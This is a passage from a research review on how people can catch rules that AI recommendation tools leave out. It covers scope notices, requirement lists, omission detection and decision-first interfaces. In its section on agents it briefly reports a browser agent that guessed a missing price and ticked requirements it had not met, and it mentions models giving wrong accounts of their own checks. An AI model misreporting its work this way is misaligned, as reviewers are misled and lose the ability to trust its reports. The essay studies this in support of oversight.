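Everyone took the test on new applicants and without the chatbot, so the chatbot groups had learned something lasting about the charts' limits. Extra time may account for part of their improvement. They spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot, and they also did better on questions answerable from the charts. But the two chatbot groups took about the same time, so time does not explain why the second chart helped.

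In earlier interviews with nine people, Xuan and colleagues found that participants filled gaps in a chart with plausible guesses about how it worked. Showing all the charts side by side did not reliably correct those guesses, because people interpreted the other charts based on their first mistake. For the purchasing report, this suggests pairing "Not checked: storage limits" with a link to the licence. But the study measured understanding, and a manager who understands the notice may still order too much.

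### What readers conclude when a rule is not mentioned

Without a scope statement, two careful readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same report. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, analyse this with a mathematical model in which an algorithm sees every fact about a case but can show a person only a few. A *naive* reader learns from the facts she sees and keeps her ordinary expectations about the rest. A *sophisticated* reader also knows how the algorithm chooses facts, and draws conclusions from its choice. If X is the full set of facts, I is the selection shown, X_I is the content of those facts and σ is the method of choosing them, their beliefs are

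naive: P(X | X_I)

sophisticated: P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I).

One of the methods Guo and Spiess study is to show the facts that differ most from what the reader would expect. Suppose the purchasing report has room for one fact. The recommended quantity breaks the storage cap on 10% of orders, and delivery is late on 20%, independently of the cap. A breach scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for surprise and a late delivery scores 0.8, so the report shows every breach. If the order is within the cap, storage scores only 0.1. Delivery scores at least 0.2, even when it is on time, so the report shows delivery instead.

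Now the manager reads "Delivery: on time" and nothing about storage. A naive manager still puts the chance of a breach at 10%, while a sophisticated one puts it at zero because the only line would have been used to report a breach if there were one.

| When the report shows only delivery | Actual chance of a breach | Naive estimate | Sophisticated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool has the licence | 0% | 10% | 0% |
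| Nobody entered the licence | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The sophisticated manager does better as long as someone has entered the licence in the tool. Otherwise the report never mentions storage, and her reasoning leads her to approve unlawful orders with complete confidence. A notice reading "Not checked: storage limits" would return her estimate to 10% and leave the naive manager's unchanged. Both managers already have the storage rule in mind, but a manager who has forgotten it needs the notice as a reminder.

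Guo and Spiess also show why designers should not count on readers to infer hidden facts from an algorithm's choice of what to show. In one of their examples, a case has two facts. The first is 0 or 1, and the second is 0 or an odd number, here 11. All four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm shows the first fact if the two add up to an odd number and the second fact otherwise. A sophisticated reader can always work out the hidden fact. A naive reader has an average squared error of 15.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always shown the second fact.

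They recommend designing for naive readers, partly because finding the best selection for sophisticated ones can be computationally intractable. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulations with housing data, and they expect real people to be a mix of the two types. For an unlisted rule, it is safer to state the exclusion explicitly than to leave readers to infer it.

### Telling people where a model fails

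A notice can also describe the kinds of cases a model tends to get wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each person worked on 30 items with no AI, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its weak spots. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 95% on 20 ordinary items, 40% on five items from one difficult group and 20% on five from another. On the difficult items, the people given descriptions saw a notice such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

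People who saw the descriptions were more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people who had no AI. They were not more accurate on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate by themselves. In all three tasks, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who had the AI without descriptions.

The descriptions clearly helped with one difficult group, two similar species of woodpecker. People who had only the AI's help did worse on these than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions removed that harm. In the fake-review task, the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on the group where the AI was 20% accurate, even though anyone who reversed its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

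A notice that "solvent orders are often too large" would still leave the manager unsure whether this order is too large. With the notice "Not checked: storage limits," she would know to compare the order with the document that sets those limits.

### Whether people keep reading the notice

A manager who sees the same notice every week may stop reading it, but there is little direct evidence on this. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) concludes from ratings by 52 respondents that AI disclaimers are ineffective, but did not measure whether the respondents had read them. It recommends testing repeated exposure and warnings tied to specific claims. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) showed participants a message about risk only once, and leaves open whether the effects last.

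The repeated prompts in the house-pricing experiment still affected people's predictions in the second set of 12 houses. This is mildly reassuring, but 24 houses in one study are a poor guide to a year of weekly orders. Experience may also weaken the notice's effect. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), controlled studies suggest that the accuracy people observe often influences them more than the accuracy they are told about. A manager whose last 50 orders were lawful may decide that the storage notice is a formality.

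Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such notices short and limiting them to common or serious problems, because people who see alerts constantly begin to ignore them. The shop could print the storage notice only on orders for solvents and other restricted goods, but someone would have to know which goods have storage limits.

### Who knows what was left out

Designers can't list a rule they don't know is missing, but they can list what the tool did use, as in "Based only on price, expected demand and shelf life". For a simple tool with fixed inputs, this list is complete and easy to produce, though the manager has to think of storage herself. A list of exclusions would remind her, but only of the rules its author thought of.

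Language models make both kinds of list less reliable. A log can show that a model received the licence, but not that the model applied it. A model's own account may also be wrong, as the closing checklists described earlier were. Xuan and colleagues wrote the descriptions of each chart's limits themselves, and the language model behind their chatbot compared users' questions with those descriptions. A shop could likewise have someone who knows the licence write the exclusions, but would have to update them whenever the tool or the licence changed.

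Reviewers may also take a list of exclusions as complete. If the report reads "Not checked: storage limits, delivery dates", a careful reader could reasonably infer that somebody checked the insurance policy. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that their descriptions similarly made the AI seem more reliable on items without one. People did appear to rely on the AI more for those items than when they had the AI alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. This extra reliance was justified in their experiment, because the AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items, but it would not be justified for a rule that whoever wrote the list had overlooked.

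Combining the two lists might help: "Based only on price, expected demand and shelf life. No legal or contractual limits checked, including storage limits." The first sentence rules out the inference about insurance, and the second still reminds reviewers of the licence. But this wording is longer, and despite "including", people may still treat the one named limit as the only one that matters. An experiment could test this by leaving out a second rule that participants know and counting how many still apply it.

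## Listing the rules and checking each one

A shop that prints "Not checked: storage limits" could print the limit as well. The purchasing report might end with the line "Licence: stock plus this order is at most 60 units" and two boxes, "Met" and "Not met". The manager would have to tick one before approving the order. This is a *requirement list*, a display of the rules that apply to a case, where the reviewer checks each rule separately.

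### From an open question to closed ones

To answer an open question such as "Is anything missing?", the manager has to think of every rule that might apply, decide which ones do, and check the order against each. She never knows whether she has thought of them all. The closed question "Is stock plus this order at most 60 units?" takes one addition and has a definite answer.

With a requirement list, the manager checks whether the recommendation follows each rule, instead of having to work out which rules it leaves out. Whoever writes the list still has to work out which rules apply, but they can do it once, with the licence in front of them and no order waiting. Without the list, the manager would have to do this every week.

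The format might also prevent other errors. An order for 80 units fails the check just as clearly as an order for 100, so a manager who uses the list has little reason to average. A manager who wants the extra sales can still order too much, but she would have to tick "Not met" or give a false answer.

The list can't help directly with a rule that its writer left off. Let c be the share of breaches that involve a rule on the list, k the chance that the reviewer catches one of those, and u the chance that she catches any other breach. The share of all breaches she catches is then

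ck + (1 − c)u.

The value of c depends on who writes the list, which could be an institution, the user or a second AI.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

When a person sued over a debt does not respond, a court can grant the company suing them a *default judgment*. In Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court is often the only party that checks the company's paperwork. The court handles as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and must verify more than a dozen requirements.

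Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

The researchers worked with judges and court attorneys to turn the legal requirements for these cases into a list of seven. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked each to review 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. All the students had the list and marked each requirement as satisfied or not satisfied. One group also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the case file.

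| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shows the last payment date, and the company sued within four years | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Evidence shows every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
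| A contract or statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| A sworn declaration supports the request | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| The request asks for no more than the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The AI's advice improved accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average and cut review time by about a quarter. The accuracy gains were statistically clear for the first three requirements, which involve searching many pages for a particular fact.

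Accuracy also counts met requirements that students correctly marked as met, so it doesn't show how many failed requirements they caught. The published rates imply that students without the AI caught 67 of 89 failed requirements and students with it caught 75. Six of the eight extra catches were requests for too much money. Much of the rest of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When checking the last payment date, for example, students wrongly rejected about 42 cases without the AI and about 23 with it.

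The AI was wrong on about 7% of requirements. According to Worledge and colleagues, students caught most of these mistakes, but on each requirement they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that students without the AI had judged correctly. Students with the AI were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though the researchers did not show that the difference was statistically significant. Having a recommendation for every requirement probably helped, because students could see what the AI had concluded about each one and where to check it.

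Because both groups had the list, the experiment measures the effect of adding AI advice to a list, but not the effect of the list itself. The only evidence for the latter is a rough comparison with the court. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. In the experiment, students without the AI rejected 8 of 11 such cases. The researchers suggest that the list, which the court's standard procedure lacks, may have made the students more accurate. But the students also had more than twice as long per case and had just finished their training.

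If a student ran out of time in the experiment, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. This would be dangerous in a real court, because an attorney reading the record later could not tell an unchecked requirement from one that had passed. A third option, "Not checked", would avoid this.

An institution must also keep its list up to date. The seven requirements describe the court's practice in September 2025, and some of its judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay. Worledge and colleagues designed their software so that people can add or remove requirements, but they acknowledge that rules are harder to change once they are built into software.

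### Plans checked against the user's own rules

No institution can list a particular client's wishes or a particular family's arrangements. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool that builds the list from the user's request. A language model picks out the rules in the request and translates each into a formal statement. It then translates each statement back into ordinary English, and the user ticks the rules the model understood correctly.

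A separate program called a *model checker* tests the plan against the ticked rules. It examines every state the plan passes through, which matters because a plan can start lawfully and break a rule later. In the notation the tool uses, G means that a condition must hold in every state, so the solvent cap would be

G (stock ≤ 60).

A plan to order 30 units a week would satisfy this rule in the first week but break it in the third if the shop sold nothing. The tool shows the user which rules a plan broke and sends the same information to the language model, which gets up to three attempts before the user has to step in.

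The model checker applies each formal rule exactly, unlike a language model that fills in its own checklist, so the weak points are the translation and the user's memory. The checker won't apply the cap if the manager forgets to mention the licence in her request or leaves the cap's box unticked.

The tool also lets users soften each rule with a slider that sets how strictly the tool enforces it. The tool is less likely to check a plan against a rule with a low setting. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a counsellor has to escort members of a family through a hospital one at a time, partly because of the hospital's safety protocols. She starts with every rule at 100%. When the first few plans fail, she lowers one rule to 50%, thinking she might be able to take two people together. The example shows how easily someone can treat a rule as a preference when it blocks a plan. A slider is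 sensible for preferences, but binding rules should not have one.

Twelve people tried the tool with and without its main features. They rated the plans and the tool higher with model checking, but these ratings do not show whether people noticed more broken rules.

### An agent's requirements and assumptions

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured whether a list helped people find errors. They studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 people asked it to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

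The researchers then tried several ways of summarising what the agent had done. The most promising display listed the assumptions behind the answer and the task's requirements, marking whether the agent had met each requirement. An assumption might be that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. People recognised 65% of wrong answers with this display, compared with 39% using a flowchart of the agent's steps. But each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

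In the final study, the researchers added the list to the agent's ordinary record of its work and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the list and four without it. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Without the list | With the list | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
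| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is an *effect size*, which expresses a difference relative to how much individual results vary. To calculate it for two separate sets of results, researchers divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation and then shrink the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate it:

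g = (difference in averages ÷ standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1)).

Here df is the total number of results minus two. People found errors about 41 seconds faster with the list, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

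With only 12 participants, these figures are very uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't show that the list made no difference. The interval for speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The confidence calculation also treats 22 missed errors as independent, even though they came from at most 12 people. The rise in confidence justifies a larger study but is not yet a reliable finding.

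The published averages also imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether or not they had the list. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected without the list.

The marks on the list probably contributed to the false confidence. When the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have reassured people. One participant said the display "just seems like it's 100% confident". In the shop, the same design would print the cap of 60 with a tick already beside it. It would be safer to print the cap, the current stock and the size of the order, and leave the box empty for the manager.

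### A list from a second AI

A second AI could list the rules from the documents in a case and check the first AI's work against that list. Asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. Fox and colleagues describe AbsenceBench (Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which language models saw an original document next to an edited copy. The models scored 86% to 99.5% at finding added text, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when text was removed. The proposed explanation is that models find things by attending to words, and a gap contains no words. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the loss, but a real reviewer wouldn't know where to put the placeholders.

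Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models that graded clinical notes. As described earlier, the models did little better than guessing when a fact was missing, even in paired tests that compared their scores for the faulty note and the correct version. In practice there is no correct version to compare with. When the models judged one note at a time, the best of them flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete ones, so its flags were almost useless.

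Rewording the question, asking it eight times and having software optimise the prompt did not solve the problem. Two methods that listed facts and checked each one did better. In the first, a model lists the important facts in the consultation transcript without seeing the note. Separate steps then grade how serious each fact is and check whether it appears in the note. The method flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method puts similar instructions into a single prompt and gives the model more room to reason.

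| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best model asked for one overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listing and checking in separate steps | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 2.7% (3 of 112) |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% (108 of 293) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |

Both methods still miss most omissions. They do particularly badly when a fact removed from one section of the note, such as the history, still appears in another, such as the plan. The separate steps caught the omission in none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt caught it in four.

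A further test separated the effect of the list from the effect of the closed questions. On a smaller set of notes, a model that gave one overall score had a paired result of 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. The result rose to about 0.63 when the model was given the list of facts but still gave one score, and to 0.79 when it gave a separate verdict on each fact. Most of the improvement therefore came from the separate verdicts. If people respond in the same way, which nobody tested here, printing the licence conditions at the bottom of a purchasing report would help much less than asking the manager to answer for each one.

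Averaging the verdicts also loses information. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, while notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the score. At the same rate of false alarms, a cut-off based on the average caught 7.6% of faulty notes, while flagging any note without a critical fact caught 20.6%. The second approach is the right one for binding rules, because an order that meets nine out of ten licence conditions is still unlawful.

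False alarms become a bigger problem outside the benchmark. On notes from commercial AI scribes, the separate steps flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which an earlier check had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. If 150 of every 1,000 notes had an omission, the separate steps would produce about 78 correct flags and 190 false ones. The true number of false alarms may be lower, because the earlier check could have missed some omissions. Recalibrating the single prompt on these notes cut its false alarm rate to 5.2%, and it still caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission.

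A long list makes this worse. When Fox and colleagues checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not cover them all, they flagged 98.7% of complete notes. A shop that listed every piece of storage advice would likewise produce so many warnings that the manager might stop reading them, so the list should contain only binding rules. Listing missing facts is also a poor way to find facts that are present but wrong. The method with separate steps was worse than the ordinary models at recognising altered notes, so it would need a second check.

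Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the results, because they tested a model that they use in their own company's evaluations, though that model did badly on omissions. The physician who preferred the list-based method's verdict in all ten disputed notes was also an author, but did not know which method had given which verdict. The researchers released the benchmark, so others can repeat the tests.

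A model can list only what its documents contain. The transcripts in this study contained every fact the notes should have recorded, but a second AI that had only the purchasing report would have no more information about the licence than the first one did.

### Clinicians who saw omission flags

Reviewers may not act on an omission that a second AI finds. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that highlights sentences in a medical record that seem important but are missing from an AI-written summary. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some with the highlights and some without. They marked anything important that the summary had left out, then edited the summary.

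The main result looks impressive. Clinicians without the tool found 50.4% of omissions, as mentioned earlier, while the figure with the tool was 79.0%, and reviews took about 11 minutes either way. But this measure counts an omission as found if either the clinician marked it or the tool flagged it. If T is the set of true omissions, Y the set the clinician marked and S the set the tool flagged, the measure is

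|T ∩ (Y ∪ S)| / |T|.

The combined figure credits clinicians with every omission the tool flagged correctly, even if they ignored the flags. The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). For one clinician, the combined figure rose from 20% to 68%, while the share that clinician marked rose from 20% to 33%.

The edited summaries are closer to what matters for patients. In an AI model's check of 70 of them, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without the tool. This comparison is uncertain because clinicians did not score the final summaries, but it gives no sign that the flags made them more complete.

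Only 17.7% of the tool's flags pointed to a true omission, according to the researchers' reference labels, which came from another AI model. For the clinicians' own marks, the figure was 15.2%. The tool can flag more omissions if its users accept more reading. When set to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average, it highlighted between 62% and 72% of the source text in three collections of long documents, so a reviewer would have to read most of the original.

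The three clinicians were also co-authors, and the tool they used was an earlier version. Bedi and colleagues call the study preliminary.

### Rules left off the list

The main objection to a requirement list is that it may make any rule left off it harder to find. A manager who has ticked "Met" beside nine licence conditions may feel she has finished and never think to check the insurance policy. Research on part-list cuing, in which seeing some items can make others harder to remember, gives this objection some support.

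Even if the objection is right, a good list can prevent more breaches than it causes. Suppose a manager without a list catches half of all breaches. With a list that covers the rules involved in 90 of every 100 breaches, she catches 95% of those 90 and, in the worst case, none of the other ten. She still catches about 86 instead of 50. Under these assumptions, the list does harm overall only if it covers fewer than about 53% of breaches. However, she would have caught five of the ten breaches she now misses, and counting breaches understates the harm if those five were the most serious.

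None of these studies tested the objection directly, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Every student in the default-judgment study had a complete list of the requirements that the researchers scored, so no rule was missing for them to overlook. VeriPlan's users rated the tool, and Fox and colleagues tested models.

The clinicians' results come closest to testing whether flags distract people from omissions the tool misses. The tool flagged 56.7% of the true omissions, and clinicians using it found about half of the remaining 43.3% (22.3% of the total). Clinicians without the tool found a similar share of all omissions, 50.4%, so there is no sign that the flags distracted people from the rest.

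It is weak evidence against the objection, though. The omissions that the tool missed may have been easier or harder to find than average, so the fair comparison would be with how often unassisted clinicians found those same omissions. The clinicians also had the source document and instructions to look for missing content, both of which a manager lacks when she approves a routine order from a list that seems complete.

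People may also be less likely to suspect that a condition is missing from a long list than from a short one. When the display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study showed few or no assumptions, two participants worried that it had left something out.

A direct test would use managers who know about both the licence cap and a lower limit in the insurance policy. Some would review orders without a list, and others with a list that included only the cap. Some of the orders would meet the cap but break the insurance limit. If managers with the list approved more of those orders than managers without it, the objection would be right. A third group could have the same incomplete list with a final question, "Does any other rule apply?", to see whether asking the open question again reminds them of the insurance policy.

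## When and how the reviewer sees the recommendation

The purchasing tool shows its recommendation of 100 units before the manager has thought about the order. The shop could ask her to enter her own quantity first, have the tool comment on that quantity, or switch off the recommendation for some orders. The tool still wouldn't have the licence, so these changes can help only if they make her more likely to think of the cap or less likely to abandon it afterwards.

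| Design | When she might think of the cap | How she could still order too much |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | While checking the 100 units | She checks price and demand, then approves |
| Own decision first | While working out a quantity | She enters 60, sees 100 and changes her mind |
| Tool criticises her decision | While working out a quantity | The tool warns that ordering 60 will lose sales |
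| No recommendation for some orders | While working out a quantity for those orders | The tool still makes a recommendation for solvents |

### Flight plans from an incomplete tool

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran the closest early experiment. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute flights around storms. Their planning tool treated weather forecasts as certain, so it did not account for something pilots know, which is that storms can grow or move unexpectedly.

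Ten pilots drew their own routes, and the tool only calculated fuel, arrival times and suitable altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain, then request the shortest route within those limits. For the last ten, the tool displayed a route as soon as it detected a problem, though they could also draw or request others.

The researchers chose one of the four cases because the tool's automatic suggestion was poor. The suggested route from Cheyenne to San Antonio met the strictest limits a pilot could set, which were no turbulence and no rain, but it passed between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. The tool suggested a better route, farther west, only to pilots who relaxed those limits.

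| What the tool offered | Pilots who chose the poor route | Pilots who explored more than one direction in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations for routes the pilot drew | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| A route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A route immediately | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The pilots who drew their own routes are close to an unaided baseline. The groups were tiny, and even if the design made no difference, a gap at least as wide as one pilot in ten versus four in ten would appear about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

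How the pilots reached their decisions is more informative. Nine of the ten who saw a route immediately explored another direction rather than accepting it blindly. But several worked out the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and went back to the tool's suggestion by default. One of them later said he would prefer the western route. A manager could make the same mistake by considering 60 units, rejecting that because of the lost sales, and returning to 100 without checking it as strictly.

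An easier case suggests why drawing a route helped. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. In each group that could get a route from the tool, nine of the ten pilots chose the one it suggested. Of the ten who drew their own, only two chose that route, and six stayed further from the storm. The pilots who drew routes had to pick each leg, so they zoomed in where the shortest path passed close to the storm and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked only at the national map, where the suggested route seemed fine.

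Drawing the route helped because it made pilots look at the place where the missing consideration mattered. This explanation is more useful than saying that pilots trusted the tool too much. If the manager has to type a quantity, she may still think only about sales, but she would be more likely to remember the storage limit if she had to enter where the solvent will go.

Pilots who worked without suggestions sometimes chose worse routes. In another case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer than going north. In the Texas case, one pilot in this group picked one leg at a time without comparing the overall directions, and ended up with a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Pilots generally liked the tool, and one said using it was "like delegating responsibility".

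Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined results from the 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. They warned that this influence can push people strongly towards a poor decision when the tool's limitations lead to a poor recommendation.

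The pilots' case resembles the solvent order because the experts knew something important that the tool did not consider. However, the poor route did not break a definite limit, and the pilots could see the storms on their screens. The manager's cap is clearer than the pilots' judgement about storms, but she has to remember it or look it up.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

None of the pilots had to commit to a route before seeing the tool's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think about AI advice: having them decide before seeing it, delaying it, and showing it only on request. In the experiment, with 199 people, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The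 designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so a shop could not count on them to help every manager equally.

Deciding first gives the manager a chance to remember the cap, but she may abandon her decision after seeing the recommendation. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2023) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people estimated whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. People made an estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. Their first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and they made 32% of those estimates worse after seeing the algorithm's.

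A manager who enters 60 and then sees a recommendation of 100 could likewise change her order to 80. The shop could hide the recommendation until the order is final, but then the recommendation would only be useful for checking past orders. The shop could also ask her to explain any change, which is a mild way of making her accountable for it.

Recommendations can also change how much evidence people want before they say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI help. Others saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The rest had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

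The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two kinds of cases apart from their readiness to say yes. For the manager, let H be the share of lawful orders she approves and F the share of unlawful orders she approves. If Z converts each share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

ability: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

A manager who approves 84% of lawful orders and 16% of unlawful ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If c falls to −0.3 and d′ stays the same, she approves about 90% of lawful orders and 24% of unlawful ones. With equal numbers of each, her overall accuracy falls only from 84% to 83%, but she approves about 50% more unlawful orders.

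In the word puzzles, all three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI. The tools without a recommendation did not clearly change it. Overall accuracy was similar in every group, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the change in c. People who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no more stable.

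This warning is useful for binding rules, where wrongly approving an order is usually worse than wrongly questioning one. But the puzzles put all the evidence on the screen, so they test how people judge visible evidence, not whether they look for a missing rule. People also took longer when they explored without a recommendation, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation.

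### Criticism of the reviewer's decision

A tool can also wait until the reviewer acts, then comment only if it detects a mistake, which researchers call *critiquing*. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of critiquing with medical technologists who had to identify antibodies in blood, a task that helps hospitals avoid dangerous transfusions. Across four cases, the group that used a critiquing system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than the group with no decision support (p < 0.000005).

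The comparison with unaided technologists makes this strong evidence that criticism can help. It doesn't show that criticism works better than a recommendation, because nobody in the comparison group received one. The pooled result also can't show how much of the benefit remained when the system's knowledge was incomplete. *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999) is a further evaluation by the same group.

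When a rule is unlisted, critiquing still leaves the reviewer to do her own search, but it adds two risks. If the manager enters 100 and the tool flags nothing, she may assume the order has passed a check, like the students who received no warning about an unsafe medicine. If she correctly enters 60, the tool may warn that she is ordering too little to meet demand. That warning would be accurate about sales but would push her towards breaking the cap. A tool that flagged only breaches of the rules it holds, and did not comment on quantities, would avoid the second risk.

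### Arguments for and against each option

*Evaluative AI* gives people evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires anyone who reports a post to explain why it is illegal, so participants had to choose the provision of German criminal law that applied.

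One group had no AI help, another saw a single suggested provision with a short explanation, and the third saw arguments for and against the possible provisions. Both AI groups received correct help with one illegal post and faulty help with another. The faulty help favoured a provision that was closely related to the correct one, too broad, or irrelevant.

| | One suggestion with an explanation | Arguments for and against |
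|---|---|---|
| Correct provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain from showing arguments when the AI was wrong is large and statistically clear. The small loss when it was right may be real or due to chance. If both measured differences are accurate, showing arguments gives better results overall when the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. A very accurate tool might do better with a plain suggestion, unless its rare errors are especially serious.

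Arguments helped most when the AI favoured a closely related provision. People were already better at spotting an irrelevant one, which left less room for improvement. The study also reports that almost everyone in that situation "misrouted" the post, but this is probably weak evidence of poor judgement. "Misrouted" covered anyone who did not mark the post as out of scope, which seems to include the many people who chose the correct provision.

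Although choices improved, two trained raters found no reliable difference between the groups in the quality of participants' written explanations. The arguments also did not make people less likely to choose severe action, such as removing the post, when the AI favoured a provision that was too broad.

Every group saw the same list of possible provisions, which included the correct one. The study therefore measured commission errors, by testing whether people could reject a wrong suggestion with the right answer in front of them. If the purchasing tool listed arguments for and against ordering 60, 80 and 100 units, the arguments against 100 might mention unsold stock and cash flow but not the licence. The manager might then believe she had considered both sides. The format could still help if it made her look for her own reasons against the order, but the experiment did not test that. Its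 main accuracy tests also compared only the two AI groups, so they do not show whether either group did better than people working unaided.

### The effort of rejecting a recommendation

The manager may find the problem and still approve the order because changing it is a nuisance. *Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. They could see the original tables and either accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Some also had to type in the correct figure when they flagged one.

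That extra step led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. It may have discouraged them from admitting that a figure was wrong, or from looking closely at it. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and neither did showing people only correct or only faulty figures at the start. Their attitudes mattered more, as people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures.

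Participants could find each of these errors by comparing two numbers on the page. Scepticism may help less when the rule isn't on the page, but the effort of correcting an order probably matters either way. Many approval screens have one button for accepting a recommendation and a longer form for changing it. To correct the solvent order, the manager would also have to find the cap and the current stock.

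The shop could let her stop an order by ticking "Problem with this order" and work out the quantity later. Asking for her own quantity before showing the recommendation would also reduce the imbalance, because she would have to type a number whether or not she agreed with it. Both suggestions are inferences from the experiment.

### Recommendations for some cases only

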